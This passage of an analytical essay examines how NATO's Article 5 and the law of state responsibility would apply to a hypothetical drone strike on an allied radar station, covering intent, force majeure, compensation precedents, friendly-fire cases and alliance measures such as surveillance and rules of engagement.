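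This gave the United States a public promise within a day and gave the other allies almost three weeks to see evidence. But nobody in 2001 doubted that the attack was deliberate, and the ally that had been attacked was also supplying the evidence. After the radar station strike, the allies would already know whose aircraft it was, so the condition would have to concern control or intent, for example that the neighbour's forces had ordered the strike. The neighbour would hold much of the evidence, and if it refused to cooperate, the allies might never be able to say whether the condition had been met. It would help them to set a date for returning to the question and to agree beforehand on what they would infer from a refusal. Whether a strike that nobody ordered could count as an armed attack is a separate legal question.

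Stoltenberg took a more modest course after Przewodów. He gave a finding but called it preliminary and said the allies should await the investigation. That committed nobody to future action and quickly reduced the fear that Russia had attacked Poland. The same approach could work for the radar station if the first evidence pointed clearly towards an accident. It would be riskier if the evidence were balanced, because the allies would have less confidence in the next finding if the Secretary General suggested an accident on the first day and had to retract that suggestion a week later.

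If the evidence suggested that a cyberattack had hijacked the weapon, the Council would probably not name the culprit, because NATO leaves the attribution of cyberattacks to its members. In July 2021, the Council acknowledged that Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had held China responsible for the compromise of Microsoft's Exchange email servers, but it made no finding of its own. National intelligence agencies collect most of the evidence, and governments differ over how much proof they want and how much they are willing to reveal.

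In the case of the radar station, all 32 allies might agree on the aircraft's track and on who owned it, while only four or five accused a third country of taking control of it and the rest said nothing. Generous and colleagues list sophisticated cyberattacks among the weapons whose origins AI could make very difficult to trace, so such divisions may become more common. The neighbour would want the accusation to be true, because that would make it another victim instead of a suspect, so the allies would need to examine any evidence of hijacking it supplied as carefully as its logs.

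## Whether an act nobody ordered can be an armed attack

If the neighbour in the radar station case is telling the truth, its lawyers could argue that Article 5 does not apply. Article 5 covers only armed attacks, they would say, and an armed attack requires someone to intend it. A machine that has escaped its operators' control carries out no state's intention, so its act is not an armed attack, however many people it has killed.

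Article 5 requires an armed attack, but lawyers disagree about whether an attack requires intent. Under some of the six explanations for the strike, somebody intended it. Even if the neighbour's lawyers are right about Article 5, the neighbour may still have broken international law and owe compensation, because a state can be responsible for harm that falls short of an armed attack.

### What Articles 5 and 6 cover

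Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty concerns "an armed attack against one or more of them in Europe or North America". The treaty does not define an armed attack, and neither Article 5 nor Article 6 mentions intent. Article 6 specifies only the location and target of an attack, which must be on an ally's territory or on its forces, ships or aircraft in certain areas. An ally's radar station on European soil qualifies as a target.

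Article 5 is based on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. Neither article defines "armed attack". The allies don't need a court to approve the North Atlantic Council's decision before they act. But Article 7 of the NATO treaty preserves their obligations under the Charter, so they cannot make an unlawful use of force lawful by calling the incident an armed attack. Lawyers therefore rely mainly on the judgments of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, for the term's meaning.

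### How much harm is enough

Nicaragua sued the United States for arming rebels and mining Nicaraguan ports. In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice separated the gravest uses of force, which count as armed attacks, from lesser ones, which do not. The court based the distinction on an operation's "scale and effects" and said a "mere frontier incident" would not qualify. It did not specify how many deaths or how much damage would make an operation an armed attack.

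Later decisions have not made the line much clearer. In 2005 a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia held that border clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even when soldiers died. In its 2003 judgment on US attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice left open the possibility that the mining of a single warship could be enough. The United States rejects the distinction and holds that any unlawful use of force can give rise to a right of self-defence.

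How serious a real drone incident must be to count as an armed attack remains unsettled. *Romania dispatch* (Coca-Constantinescu, 2026) calls it a question of great legal and political weight whether repeated incursions that injure civilians amount to an armed attack under Article 5. The strike on the radar station was more serious than any of the incursions into Romania because it killed two people and destroyed a military installation. If the neighbour had ordered it, most allied governments would probably call it an armed attack, though a cautious government could point out that it involved a single aircraft.

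### The dispute over intent

The International Court of Justice's judgment in the Nicaragua case suggests that intent matters. The court said it was difficult to decide whether raids from Nicaragua into Honduras and Costa Rica were armed attacks, because it knew too little about their circumstances and possible motivations. The motivations would have been irrelevant if only the damage counted.

The other passage is in the oil platforms judgment. During the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, both sides attacked shipping in the Persian Gulf. A missile hit the Sea Isle City, a tanker flying the US flag, in October 1987, and a mine damaged the American warship Samuel B. Roberts the following April. Each time, the United States blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms, claiming self-defence. The International Court of Justice rejected both claims, partly because nobody had shown that the mine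 that hit another ship, the Bridgeton, in July 1987 was laid with the "specific intention of harming that ship, or other United States vessels".

The court made a similar point about the missile. If Iran had fired it from more than 100 kilometres away, as the United States alleged, it "could not have been aimed at the specific vessel" and could only have been programmed to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. A missile programmed this way resembles an autonomous weapon that searches for a class of target. On a strict reading of the court's reasoning, a state could release such weapons near a busy border and deny having attacked any particular country.

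But whoever laid the mines meant them to explode under ships, though it was unclear whose. The judgment therefore somewhat supports the view that an attacker must intend to harm a particular state. The court did not decide whether a strike that nobody intended can be an armed attack. It also had other grounds for rejecting the American claims, including weak evidence, so building a general rule on one phrase is risky.

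The judgment has had many critics. *The Oil Platforms Case*, an academic study, concludes that the court dealt inadequately with the law of self-defence. William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2004 that international law does not require proof of such a specific intention, and that requiring it would encourage indiscriminate attacks. The Belgian scholar Olivier Corten, by contrast, holds that force breaches the Charter's ban only if one state means to use it against another. On that view, an accident would not be a prohibited use of force, let alone an armed attack. Tom Ruys, also Belgian, takes a middle position in which hostile intent counts most in small incidents, where the scale of the damage does not settle whether an armed attack took place.

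The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, offers a closer analogy. NATO's cyber defence centre convened the experts who wrote it, but the manual is not NATO policy. It considers a state that breaks into another's computers only to spy but unexpectedly causes severe damage. Most of the experts thought that whether this was an armed attack depended only on its scale and effects, not on intention, though some disagreed. The majority added that the victim's response would still have to be necessary, which would be hard to show after an accident.

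Requiring intent would prevent a state from using otherwise illegal force in self-defence because of a broken navigation unit, which seems a poor reason to permit it. But the victim usually cannot tell in time whether the act was intended. In the earlier calculation, a guilty neighbour was almost as likely as an innocent one to claim it had lost control, so a rule that let this claim remove the victim's right of self-defence would reward lying.

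The *Tallinn Manual* majority's approach handles both concerns better. It lets the victim respond to what it can observe, while the necessity test rules out force once the danger has passed. Both sides would usually reach the same practical result for a single aircraft that has exploded, but they would disagree if more aircraft were coming.

### Whether anyone intended what the machine did

A state may also have had intent even if the machine was out of control. People make their choices when they program and launch it, so that is when to look for intent. The court did this with the Bridgeton when it asked whether someone had laid the mine in order to harm American ships.

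If the crew in the radar station case launched an aircraft on a harmless practice flight and its computer failed, nobody intended an attack. If they sent a Harpy-type weapon to destroy any radar it found and drew the search area too wide, they intended to destroy a radar, though not this one. That would be hard to call hostile in an exercise, where the intended target would have been a dummy, but the same mistake in a war would look much more like an attack.

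Recklessness, the word the allies used for Russia's drones, falls between wanting harm and having no idea it might happen. A government would be reckless if it knew that its aircraft sometimes don't respond to recall commands and flew them along the border anyway. No judgment of the International Court of Justice establishes that recklessness is enough for an armed attack. Treating it as enough would be a reasonable extension of the law, but the allies would be making new law if they relied on it.

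Another question is whose intention counts. If an officer ordered the strike against the government's wishes, the ministers could truthfully say they had not intended it, even though a member of their armed forces had. A state is normally responsible for what its officers do in their official role, so the ministers' innocence would not make the strike an accident. Their innocence would still give the ally good reason, before considering force, to ask whether the officer was under arrest.

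Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, since the drone's operators had chosen a category of target and not a victim. The point is strong in criminal law, where a court generally has to establish one person's intent before it can convict, but a council does not have to convict anyone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. The existing law of state responsibility already provides some of these obligations for states, because it generally does not require intent.

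### Responsibility without an attack

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Courts treat many of them as statements of existing law, although they are not a treaty. Under these articles, a state is responsible when it breaches an obligation through conduct that the law attributes to it. The articles contain no general requirement of intent, so intent matters only if the obligation itself requires it.

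The obligation to respect another country's airspace does not appear to require intent. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that unauthorised flights by aircraft "belonging to or under the control of" another government infringe a state's sovereignty. The "or" means that a government's aircraft is covered even if nobody controls it. However, the American flights in that case were deliberate, so the court had no reason to consider a runaway aircraft. Coca-Constantinescu applies the same principle to the drone that hit Galați and suggests that Russia may be responsible even without evidence of targeting, because mass attacks near the border predictably send drones across it.

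Under the Commission's Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs and officials even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The article concerns people and institutions, so it does not cover a drone that ignores a recall order. A drone, like a rifle, is a weapon and not an organ of the state. The armed forces are the organ, and their conduct consists of choosing, testing, programming and launching the drone, and failing to stop it.

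The drone is better treated as equipment than as a disobedient official. Article 7 covers officials only when they act in an official capacity, so the neighbour could argue that its drone had stopped doing so once it was over the border. Treating the drone as equipment is simpler and avoids that argument. This approach also covers machine-learning systems, because a government that fields software it cannot fully predict has still decided to field it.

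### Whether a malfunction is an excuse

The neighbour could also plead force majeure, the defence that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it materially impossible to keep an obligation. The Commission's commentary gives the example of bad weather driving a state's aircraft into another country. The event must be beyond the state's control, and the defence fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation.

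A computer failure could qualify in principle. The neighbour would have to show that it could not have foreseen the failure and had not caused it through neglect. This would be difficult for an armed drone, since armed forces know that radios fail and that software contains errors. The US directive described earlier lists such failures and requires tests for them. A design that gave the drone no independent way to end its flight when the link failed would also count against the neighbour.

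The defence also fails when a state has "assumed the risk" of the event. Under the Commission's commentary, the state must have accepted the risk unequivocally, and towards the countries to which it owes the obligation. Launching an autonomous drone is probably not enough, though a public promise to bear the cost of any malfunction might be. The better argument against the neighbour is therefore that it helped to cause the failure, but this requires evidence about maintenance and testing that the neighbour holds.

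Cases involving jamming are harder to judge. On 5 June 2026, a week after the crash in Galați, a Ukrainian naval drone exploded near an oil terminal in the Romanian port of Constanța. According to Coca-Constantinescu, Ukraine confirmed the drone was its own and said Russian jamming had pushed it off course. Coca-Constantinescu finds no settled rule in the law of armed conflict for deciding who is responsible when one side's interference sends the other side's weapon into a third country.

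Under the general law of responsibility, two states can each be responsible for the same damage, which answers at least part of the question. Russia could be responsible for the interference if it knew or should have known where the jamming would send the drone, and Ukraine could be responsible for sending an explosive boat through waters where it could expect jamming. Each state's responsibility could be decided separately. The same reasoning would apply if a third country had jammed the aircraft that hit the radar station. If the ally's own jamming had diverted the aircraft, the ally could claim less compensation.

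Even if the neighbour successfully pleaded force majeure, it might still have to compensate others for their losses, because the Commission's Article 27 leaves that question open.

### Two cases of payment without intent

On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. The Soviet Union had lost control of it. Canada and the United States spent months searching for the debris, and Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million.

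Canada based its claim against the Soviet Union on a 1972 treaty that makes a state absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. It therefore did not have to prove fault, and it did not accuse the Soviet Union of aiming at it. Canada also argued that the debris had violated its sovereignty just by entering its territory, and complained that Moscow had given no warning. A government whose drone had crossed a border could face the sovereignty and warning arguments but not the treaty argument, because there is no equivalent treaty for military drones, and a 1952 convention on damage by foreign aircraft excludes military aircraft.

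In the other case, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew fired deliberately, having mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter. The ship's combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

The United States told the UN Security Council that the ship had acted in self-defence. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996 before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay 131.8 million dollars for this and other claims, including 61.8 million for the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

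Both disputes ended in settlements, so neither produced a ruling on accidents, but they show that governments can arrange payment without agreeing on blame. After the radar station strike, the neighbour could offer to compensate the two families and replace the radar while insisting that the aircraft had malfunctioned. The ally could accept the offer without endorsing that account. Payment can be slow, though. Canada waited three years and the Iranian families almost eight.

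### What the injured ally may do

The ally may shoot down an armed foreign drone in its own airspace without deciding whether it is under attack, because a foreign military aircraft needs permission to enter and a drone has nobody on board. National law may still restrict the forces that would have to fire. Romania passed a law in 2025 to allow its forces to shoot down unauthorised drones under specific conditions. The ally may also demand that the neighbour stop the flights, guarantee that they won't happen again and pay for the damage.

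If the neighbour refuses, the ally may take countermeasures. These are otherwise illegal acts, such as suspending an aviation agreement, that a state uses to press another to meet its obligations. The ally would usually have to ask for compliance and offer to negotiate first. Under the Commission's articles, countermeasures may not involve force. Judge Bruno Simma argued in a separate opinion in the oil platforms case that the victim of a smaller attack may still take limited military measures to defend itself, but the majority did not adopt his view.

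For an alliance, the most important difference between an armed attack and lesser harm is who may respond. After an armed attack, a victim can ask all its allies to use force in its defence. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that after a lesser use of force, only the victim could take proportionate countermeasures, and other states could not use force on its behalf. Whether allies may join in peaceful countermeasures remains unsettled. Estonia has argued that they should be able to after cyber operations, and France has disagreed. Any ally may take unfriendly but legal steps, such as expelling diplomats.

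Calling the strike an armed attack would therefore give 31 other governments a possible legal basis for using force. NATO's *Article 5*, an official explanation of the clause, confirms that they would not be obliged to use it. They could invoke the article and send only a replacement radar, which they could also send without invoking it.

### Necessity, proportionality and the launch site

Force in self-defence must be necessary to deal with the attack and proportionate to it. In the oil platforms case, the International Court of Justice called the test of necessity "strict and objective" and allowed the United States no discretion in meeting it. The court noted that the United States had complained repeatedly to Iran about mines and attacks on ships, but never about military activity on the platforms. US forces had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity" that they had not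 previously identified as a suitable target. These details suggested that destroying the platforms had not been necessary to protect shipping.

The court also considered the size of the response. The mine that damaged the Samuel B. Roberts killed nobody, but the United States responded with a wider operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates as well as platforms. The court found this disproportionate. The radar station strike killed two people, so the ally could justify more force than the United States could in 1988. The deaths would not entitle it to kill two people in return, however, because proportionality depends on how much force is needed to end the danger.

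If the only aircraft involved has exploded, the ally has nothing left to repel. Unless there was good evidence that another attack was coming, bombing the airfield the aircraft came from would be punishment, which the law of self-defence does not permit. This holds even if the neighbour ordered the strike.

Suppose four more aircraft take off. The ally should try to shoot them down over its own territory and tell the neighbour to ground the rest. If the neighbour answers, shares the aircraft's positions and asks for help bringing them down, an attack on its airfield would be unnecessary. The attack would also not stop the aircraft already in the air.

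The case for hitting the launch site becomes much stronger if the ally's defences cannot stop the drones, more are about to launch, and the neighbour cannot or will not intervene. Automatic launchers following a faulty order might produce such a situation. If an armed attack requires hostile intent, none would be under way, and the ally could fire at the drones over its own soil but not at the launcher. On the effects view, the ally could disable the launcher if nothing less would stop the deaths.

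The effects view is more sensible because people under bombardment should not have to wait for proof that someone intended the attack, and a strike limited to an automatic launcher does not treat the neighbour's whole army as an enemy. But the ally would take a legal risk, since no international court has approved force against a state that was trying and failing to stop its own weapons.

### When the weapon belongs to an ally or partner

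On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, called it a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses" in its statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). CENTCOM thanked Kuwaiti forces for their support and said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* reported that Iran claimed to have shot down the jets, but General Dan Caine, America's most senior officer, said the same day that hostile fire was not the cause.

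Some commentators quickly connected the incident with AI. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general view that a Kuwaiti Patriot missile battery, whose software helps identify targets, was responsible, but offered no evidence that AI had caused the mistake. By then, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), the Wall Street Journal had reported a different explanation from an unnamed American official, who said the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had fired three missiles at the jets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported similar information from its own sources.

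Later evidence points to a fighter as the source of the fire. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that specialists who examined images concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets, but that the public still had no full explanation of why the jets were misidentified. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, attributes the three losses to friendly fire but gives no cause. No final inquiry report was public by early December.

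If a pilot fired the missiles, the incident is of little use as evidence about autonomous weapons. A former US fighter pilot quoted by NDTV found the shooting perplexing because an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and a missing identification signal would not by itself justify firing. But Kuwaiti forces were on edge because Iranian drones were entering the country, and one had killed six American soldiers the day before. US forces make such mistakes too. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft.

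Article 5 could not have covered the Kuwaiti case, because Kuwait lies outside the area defined in Article 6, but the American reaction is still useful evidence of how governments treat such mistakes. The United States lost three aircraft to Kuwaiti missiles and thanked Kuwait within hours. This is consistent with the view that an accident is not an armed attack, but equally consistent with the view that responding with force was unnecessary, since Kuwait was a friend and was not going to fire again. Officials did not address the legal question, so the reaction does not show which view is right.

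A closer case within NATO occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. New Lines Magazine notes that the aircraft's identification signal had failed and that the American crew apparently lacked training and a piece of equipment. The system's error contributed to the deaths, although people still decided to fire. Britain did not treat the shootdown as an attack by the United States.

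The text of Article 5 does not exclude an attack by one ally on another. In practice, the weapon's owner would sit on the Council and could block consensus, and both governments would have strong reasons to call the strike an accident. The attacked ally would largely accept that explanation on trust, whereas the radar station case requires evidence. That trust could also hide a real fault, because allies eager to forgive one another may be slow to ask what the software did.

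### The radar station case under the six explanations

The table assumes that the strike was grave enough to count as an armed attack if someone intended it. It also assumes that, in every case, the ally may shoot down further aircraft over its own territory.

| Explanation | Was it an armed attack? | Is the owner responsible? | May the ally use force across the border? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Disputed; yes only if intent is unnecessary | Probably, unless it proves force majeure | Only to stop further aircraft that the owner cannot or will not stop |
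| Jamming or spoofing | Disputed if the diversion was accidental; probably yes, by the state interfering, if it steered the aircraft to the target | Probably, if it could have expected the interference | As for a fault; against the interfering state only if it attacked and more attacks are likely |
| Hijacking | Probably yes, by the hijacker | Perhaps, for poor security | Against those responsible, if the evidence is good and the danger continues |
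| Wrong instruction | Disputed | Yes, because its own personnel made the error | As for a fault |
| Learned system's unintended behaviour | Disputed; the case is stronger if the owner knew of the problem | Probably, because it chose to deploy the system | As for a fault |
| Deliberate strike | Probably yes | Yes | Only as far as necessary to stop further attacks |

Hijacking creates the greatest risk of striking back at the wrong country. The aircraft, the airfield and the admission would all point to the neighbour, while the state that intended the attack might be thousands of kilometres away. If the hijackers worked for no government, the ally's right to use force in the country where they were hiding would also be disputed.

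The ally would have to act before it knew which row applied. Under the International Court of Justice's approach, a state that claims self-defence must prove that the other side attacked it. After a mine struck the Samuel B. Roberts, investigators found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching Iranian ones, but the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It also warned that many reports of the same fact may come from a single source. The ally would have better evidence, since the neighbour has admitted ownership, but that admission would not prove intent if a court required such proof.

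The court ruled 15 years after the American attacks, and a government defending its people cannot wait that long for certainty. But it can compare the consequences of each possible mistake. If the ally does not strike back after a single deliberate attack, it can still claim compensation and defend itself if another aircraft comes. If it bombs the airfield and later learns from the records that a computer failed, it will have killed people over an accident and may itself owe compensation.

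## What a council can order while the facts are unclear

NATO can act to protect people from further incursions before it knows why an aircraft crossed a border. On 12 September 2025, two days after Russian drones flew into Poland, Secretary General Mark Rutte announced an air defence operation called Eastern Sentry. He said at the same press conference that NATO was still assessing what Russia had intended, according to Reuters' *NATO launches Eastern Sentry to bolster eastern flank after Russian drone incursion* (2025).

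The table lists eight measures within an alliance's own power, roughly from mildest to strongest. The Council does not order all of them itself. SACEUR can move a surveillance aircraft, and governments control most of their own drones and some of the rules on opening fire.

| Measure | What it protects | What the other side may read into it | How easy it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding mandate | Later decisions, against early mistakes | Little, unless the mandate assumes guilt | Easy; it ends with a report |
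| Statement blaming conduct, not intent | Allied unity | A complaint, but no threat | Hard to retract, easy to add to |
| More surveillance | Warning time | Spying on its forces | Easy; the aircraft fly home |
| Air defence reinforcements | People and bases near the border | A lasting build-up | Easy on paper, slow in practice |
| Grounding similar allied machines | People near those machines, if they share the fault | Good faith, or an admission of the same weakness | Easy once engineers find the cause |
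| Looser rules for firing at uncrewed aircraft | People under the flight path | A danger to any aircraft of its own that strays | Easy, though crews must relearn the rules |
| Forward interception, beyond allied airspace | People on both sides of the border | Entry into a war | Allies can stop, but cannot take back a shot |
| Raised readiness | Allied forces, against surprise attack | Preparation for an attack | Easy to order, harder if the other side has followed |

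The order of these measures is debatable, since putting pilots on shorter notice for a weekend is milder than firing at a missile over another country. A general rise in readiness comes last because a nervous neighbour could mistake it for the start of a war.

### Inquiries, statements and surveillance

National authorities investigated the Polish and Romanian incidents. After the missiles of November 2026, Polish teams sealed off the sites and recovered parts of the engines and guidance systems, according to Prompt Media's *NATO trimite o aeronavă AWACS în Polonia* (2026), and a Polish deputy minister presented his government's assessment to the Council. For the radar station, the Council could ask specialists from several allies to work alongside the victim's investigators. A government that doubted the victim's account could then ask its own expert. The mandate would need a deadline, since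 a government opposed to any response could otherwise keep asking for more evidence.

The council can issue a statement the same day. The wording the allies have used about Russia would be adequate, since it assigns responsibility without mentioning intent.

Extra surveillance was the only firm military result of the Council's meeting on 23 November 2026. SACEUR, General Alexus Grynkewich, authorised the deployment of an AWACS, an aircraft that carries a long-range radar. Poland had also asked for F-35 fighters, but there was no final decision on those, according to Világgazdaság's *Rendkívüli intézkedést hozott a NATO* (2026). Polish officials spoke of an aircraft for Poland, yet by 28 November an AWACS was flying from Šiauliai in Lithuania. Cenciotti (2026), in *NATO E-3A AWACS Forward Deploys to Lithuania Following Russian Airspace Violations*, quotes NATO's air command linking the deployment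 to the Polish incident and saying "more is under consideration". El Español's *La OTAN despliega un avión AWACS en Lituania para reforzar la vigilancia* (2026) notes that neither NATO nor Lithuania made clear whether this was the aircraft promised to Poland or a second one.

A radar at high altitude has a more distant horizon than one on the ground, so it detects low-flying drones sooner. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Politico that the eastern flank is short of such radars, according to a summary by the Romanian outlet Gândul. In the invented example, an AWACS would be even more useful because the strike has left a gap in the ally's radar cover. NATO could give that gap as its reason for the deployment, and the neighbour could see that it was real. A suspicious neighbour would also know that an AWACS has radar that reaches across the border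 and a crew that can direct fighters to their targets. Calling the deployment temporary, as NATO did in Lithuania, helps a little.

Romania's foreign minister hoped that more surveillance would also discourage attacks. He said it was too early to tell whether the surveillance had changed Russia's calculations in the Black Sea.

### Reinforcements and readiness

Eastern Sentry added weapons as well as sensors. Defence Industry Europe's *Eastern Sentry* lists the first offers as two F-16s and an air defence frigate from Denmark, three Rafale fighters from France and four Eurofighters from Germany. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Grynkewich said the operation would combine air and ground-based defences and increase information sharing among allies. These measures help against a drone whether it is attacking, lost or broken.

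*Operation Eastern Sentry*, from the Hungarian foreign policy institute HIIA, says Rutte presented the operation as additional surveillance and protection, not as a long-term programme, but JAPCC describes it as still one of SACEUR's highest priorities. NATO had good reason to continue, since drones kept coming. But a neighbour whose aircraft had malfunctioned once might face a permanent reinforcement. The Council could avoid this by saying at the outset what would end the reinforcement, for example that the neighbour had grounded that type of aircraft and found the fault.

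In late 2026 the allies had trouble finding equipment to send. Gândul reports that four diplomats blamed limited resources and governments' reluctance to put national equipment under NATO command. Romania had asked for equipment in October and, according to two of the diplomats, had received nothing by early December. Bronk described a significant shortage of American air-to-air missiles. On 30 November General Wiesław Kukuła, Poland's top military commander, wrote to allies that existing air defences were inadequate against both deliberate and accidental threats, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Polish military chief urges NATO allies to bolster air defenses* (2026). Rutte said the next day that SACEUR had all the tools he needed. Neither was neutral, since Kukuła was asking for equipment and Rutte was reassuring the public, but the unanswered requests support Kukuła.

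Raising readiness needs less new equipment. On 4 and 5 March 2026, allied aircraft flew two large training missions between Romania and the Baltic region. *NATO conducts large Eastern Sentry airpower training missions* (Chomsky, 2026) calls them the biggest allied air deployment of the year to that point. NATO called them a "Flexible Deterrent Option", a military term for a limited, prepared move meant to discourage an opponent. The same flights would be badly timed on the day after the radar station strike, because the neighbour's commanders might still be looking for the cause of their own failure when they saw allied fighters gathering near the border.

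### Grounding the alliance's own machines

Any allied drone that shares a component, supplier or type of navigation receiver with the aircraft that hit the radar station could fail in the same way. Governments could ground similar drones until engineers had ruled this out. The Council could recommend grounding them in national fleets, and SACEUR could stop their flights under NATO command.

None of the allied responses to Russian drones described here included a mass grounding, but armed forces do ground whole fleets of crewed aircraft. The United States grounded all its V-22 Osprey transport aircraft from December 2023 until March 2024, after a crash off Japan killed eight people. Three months without drones would be a serious loss on a tense border. If an outsider had hijacked the neighbour's aircraft, a mass grounding might be the hijacker's aim. Governments could get most of the benefit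 of a grounding by disarming the drones or flying them farther from the border.

Grounding allied drones would also make it easier to ask the neighbour to ground its own. It is the only one of the eight measures that requires something of the allies' own forces before anyone has blamed them.

### Permission to fire

Romanian pilots had permission throughout the alert to shoot down the drone that hit a block of flats in Galați in May 2026. Their two F-16s had been in the air since 1:19 am, according to the defence ministry's statement in HotNews' *MApN despre drona prăbușită în Galați*. HotNews' *MApN explică de ce nu a fost doborâtă drona* reports that radar found the drone at 1:46, while it was still over Ukraine. The drone entered Romania at 1:52 and vanished from radar at 1:56, after about ten kilometres.

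General Gheorghe Maxim said the pilots had no real chance to engage the drone safely in those four minutes. Debris from a drone shot down over a city can do as much damage as the drone itself, or more, and nobody knew at the time whether this one carried a warhead or was a decoy. It did carry a warhead, and the whole charge exploded on the roof. The pilots might have weighed the risks differently if they had known that, but the decision not to shoot was reasonable given what they knew. President Nicușor Dan also defended it, according to the drone news site DroneXL.

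Großwald's *NATO's Sentry Triad* cites Galați in arguing that a standing air defence operation deters only if governments settle the authority to fire in advance. That may be right in general, but the pilots at Galați were authorised to fire and did not have enough time to do so.

Romanian pilots did fire when they had more time. *De ce nu a fost doborâtă drona mai repede* (Cozmei, 2026) reports that on 24 July an F-16 brought down a drone that had spent over 80 minutes in Romanian airspace. It fell on uninhabited farmland, according to Cozmei's *Drona doborâtă de un F-16 românesc. Primele detalii de la MApN*. *Romania scrambles F-16 jets* (McNeil and Ghirda, 2026) describes how Romanian jets under NATO command destroyed another drone over the Black Sea two days later. A drone heading for a radar station might well cross open country, so debris would worry the pilots less than it did at Galați,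 but they might still have only four minutes.

Looser rules can save some of that time. The Kyiv Independent's *Kremlin threatens 'symmetrical actions' if Poland shoots down Russian missiles over Ukraine* reports that Poland recently introduced a procedure that lets its pilots identify a target, and perhaps engage it, without seeing it, using radar data, allied intelligence, altitude and speed. The procedure addresses the problem of bad weather, which stopped the Swedish pilot on 20 November. It also makes mistakes more likely, since a light aircraft with a dead transponder can resemble a drone on radar. The same article reports that Poland plans a no-fly zone along its border with Ukraine by early 2027. This should reduce the risk by keeping civil traffic away. *NATO shoots down Russian drones in Polish airspace* (Lendon, Yee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Poland similarly restricted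 air traffic in the east of the country for three months after the September 2025 drone incursion.

Allies find it harder to agree on such rules when there is a pilot on board. *NATO divided on how to respond to repeated Russian incursions* (Bertrand and Atwood, 2025) reports that Poland, Estonia and others wanted the Council's statement of September 2025 to warn that any further violation, even by crewed aircraft, would be met with force. Germany and some southern allies had the warning removed. Some governments had become hesitant after Grynkewich told the meeting that the jets over Estonia had probably strayed because their pilots were inexperienced. If allies shot down a stray drone over empty country, nobody would die, so a rule limited to uncrewed aircraft ought to be easier to agree. It would also help to tell the neighbour about the rule, because a government that knows its stray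 drones will be shot down has a reason to fly them elsewhere.

### The dispute of 2 December 2026

Ukraine had asked its partners to shoot down Russian missiles and drones over Ukrainian territory, which would let allies fire sooner. When NATO foreign ministers met in Brussels on 2 December, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, wanted the allies to study whether this was practical before they decided anything. In the Galați case, Romanian pilots could not use their weapons in another country's airspace. If they had been allowed to fire over Ukraine, they would have had ten minutes to shoot down the drone instead of four. But for the first six minutes it was one of many drones in a raid on Ukrainian ports, and nobody could have been sure that it would cross the border.

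Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, called the idea very good. According to European Pravda, Finland and Iceland were willing to consider it, France and Canada gave encouraging signals, and Germany, Sweden and Norway had serious reservations. Antena 3's *SUA consideră că Polonia poate doborî rachete rusești* reports that Italy's foreign minister thought it legitimate but unlikely to happen.

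The American position was unclear. On 1 December a State Department official stressed that all 32 allies would need to agree. The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio treated it as a matter of national self-defence. He said a country under missile attack could shoot the missile down, and that if Poland wanted to do so over Ukraine it would have to coordinate with Kyiv, "but I don't know why that would be controversial". That same day he also warned against enlarging the war.

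*Rubio warns against widening the Ukraine war as Poland seeks missile shootdowns* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that when journalists pressed Rutte on whether Poland should be able to act without consulting its allies, he repeated that there was no consensus. The lack of consensus rules out a NATO operation. Poland could perhaps still act with Ukraine's agreement, but it would face Russia's reaction without knowing which allies would support it.

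The ministers also failed to agree on a joint statement condemning Russia's hybrid attacks, meaning sabotage and other hostile acts short of open war. ERR reports that Britain and other allies had proposed the statement at a closed meeting of ambassadors the week before. The Russian state news agency headlined its report *Rutte announces no practical decisions after meeting of NATO foreign ministers* (TASS, 2026).

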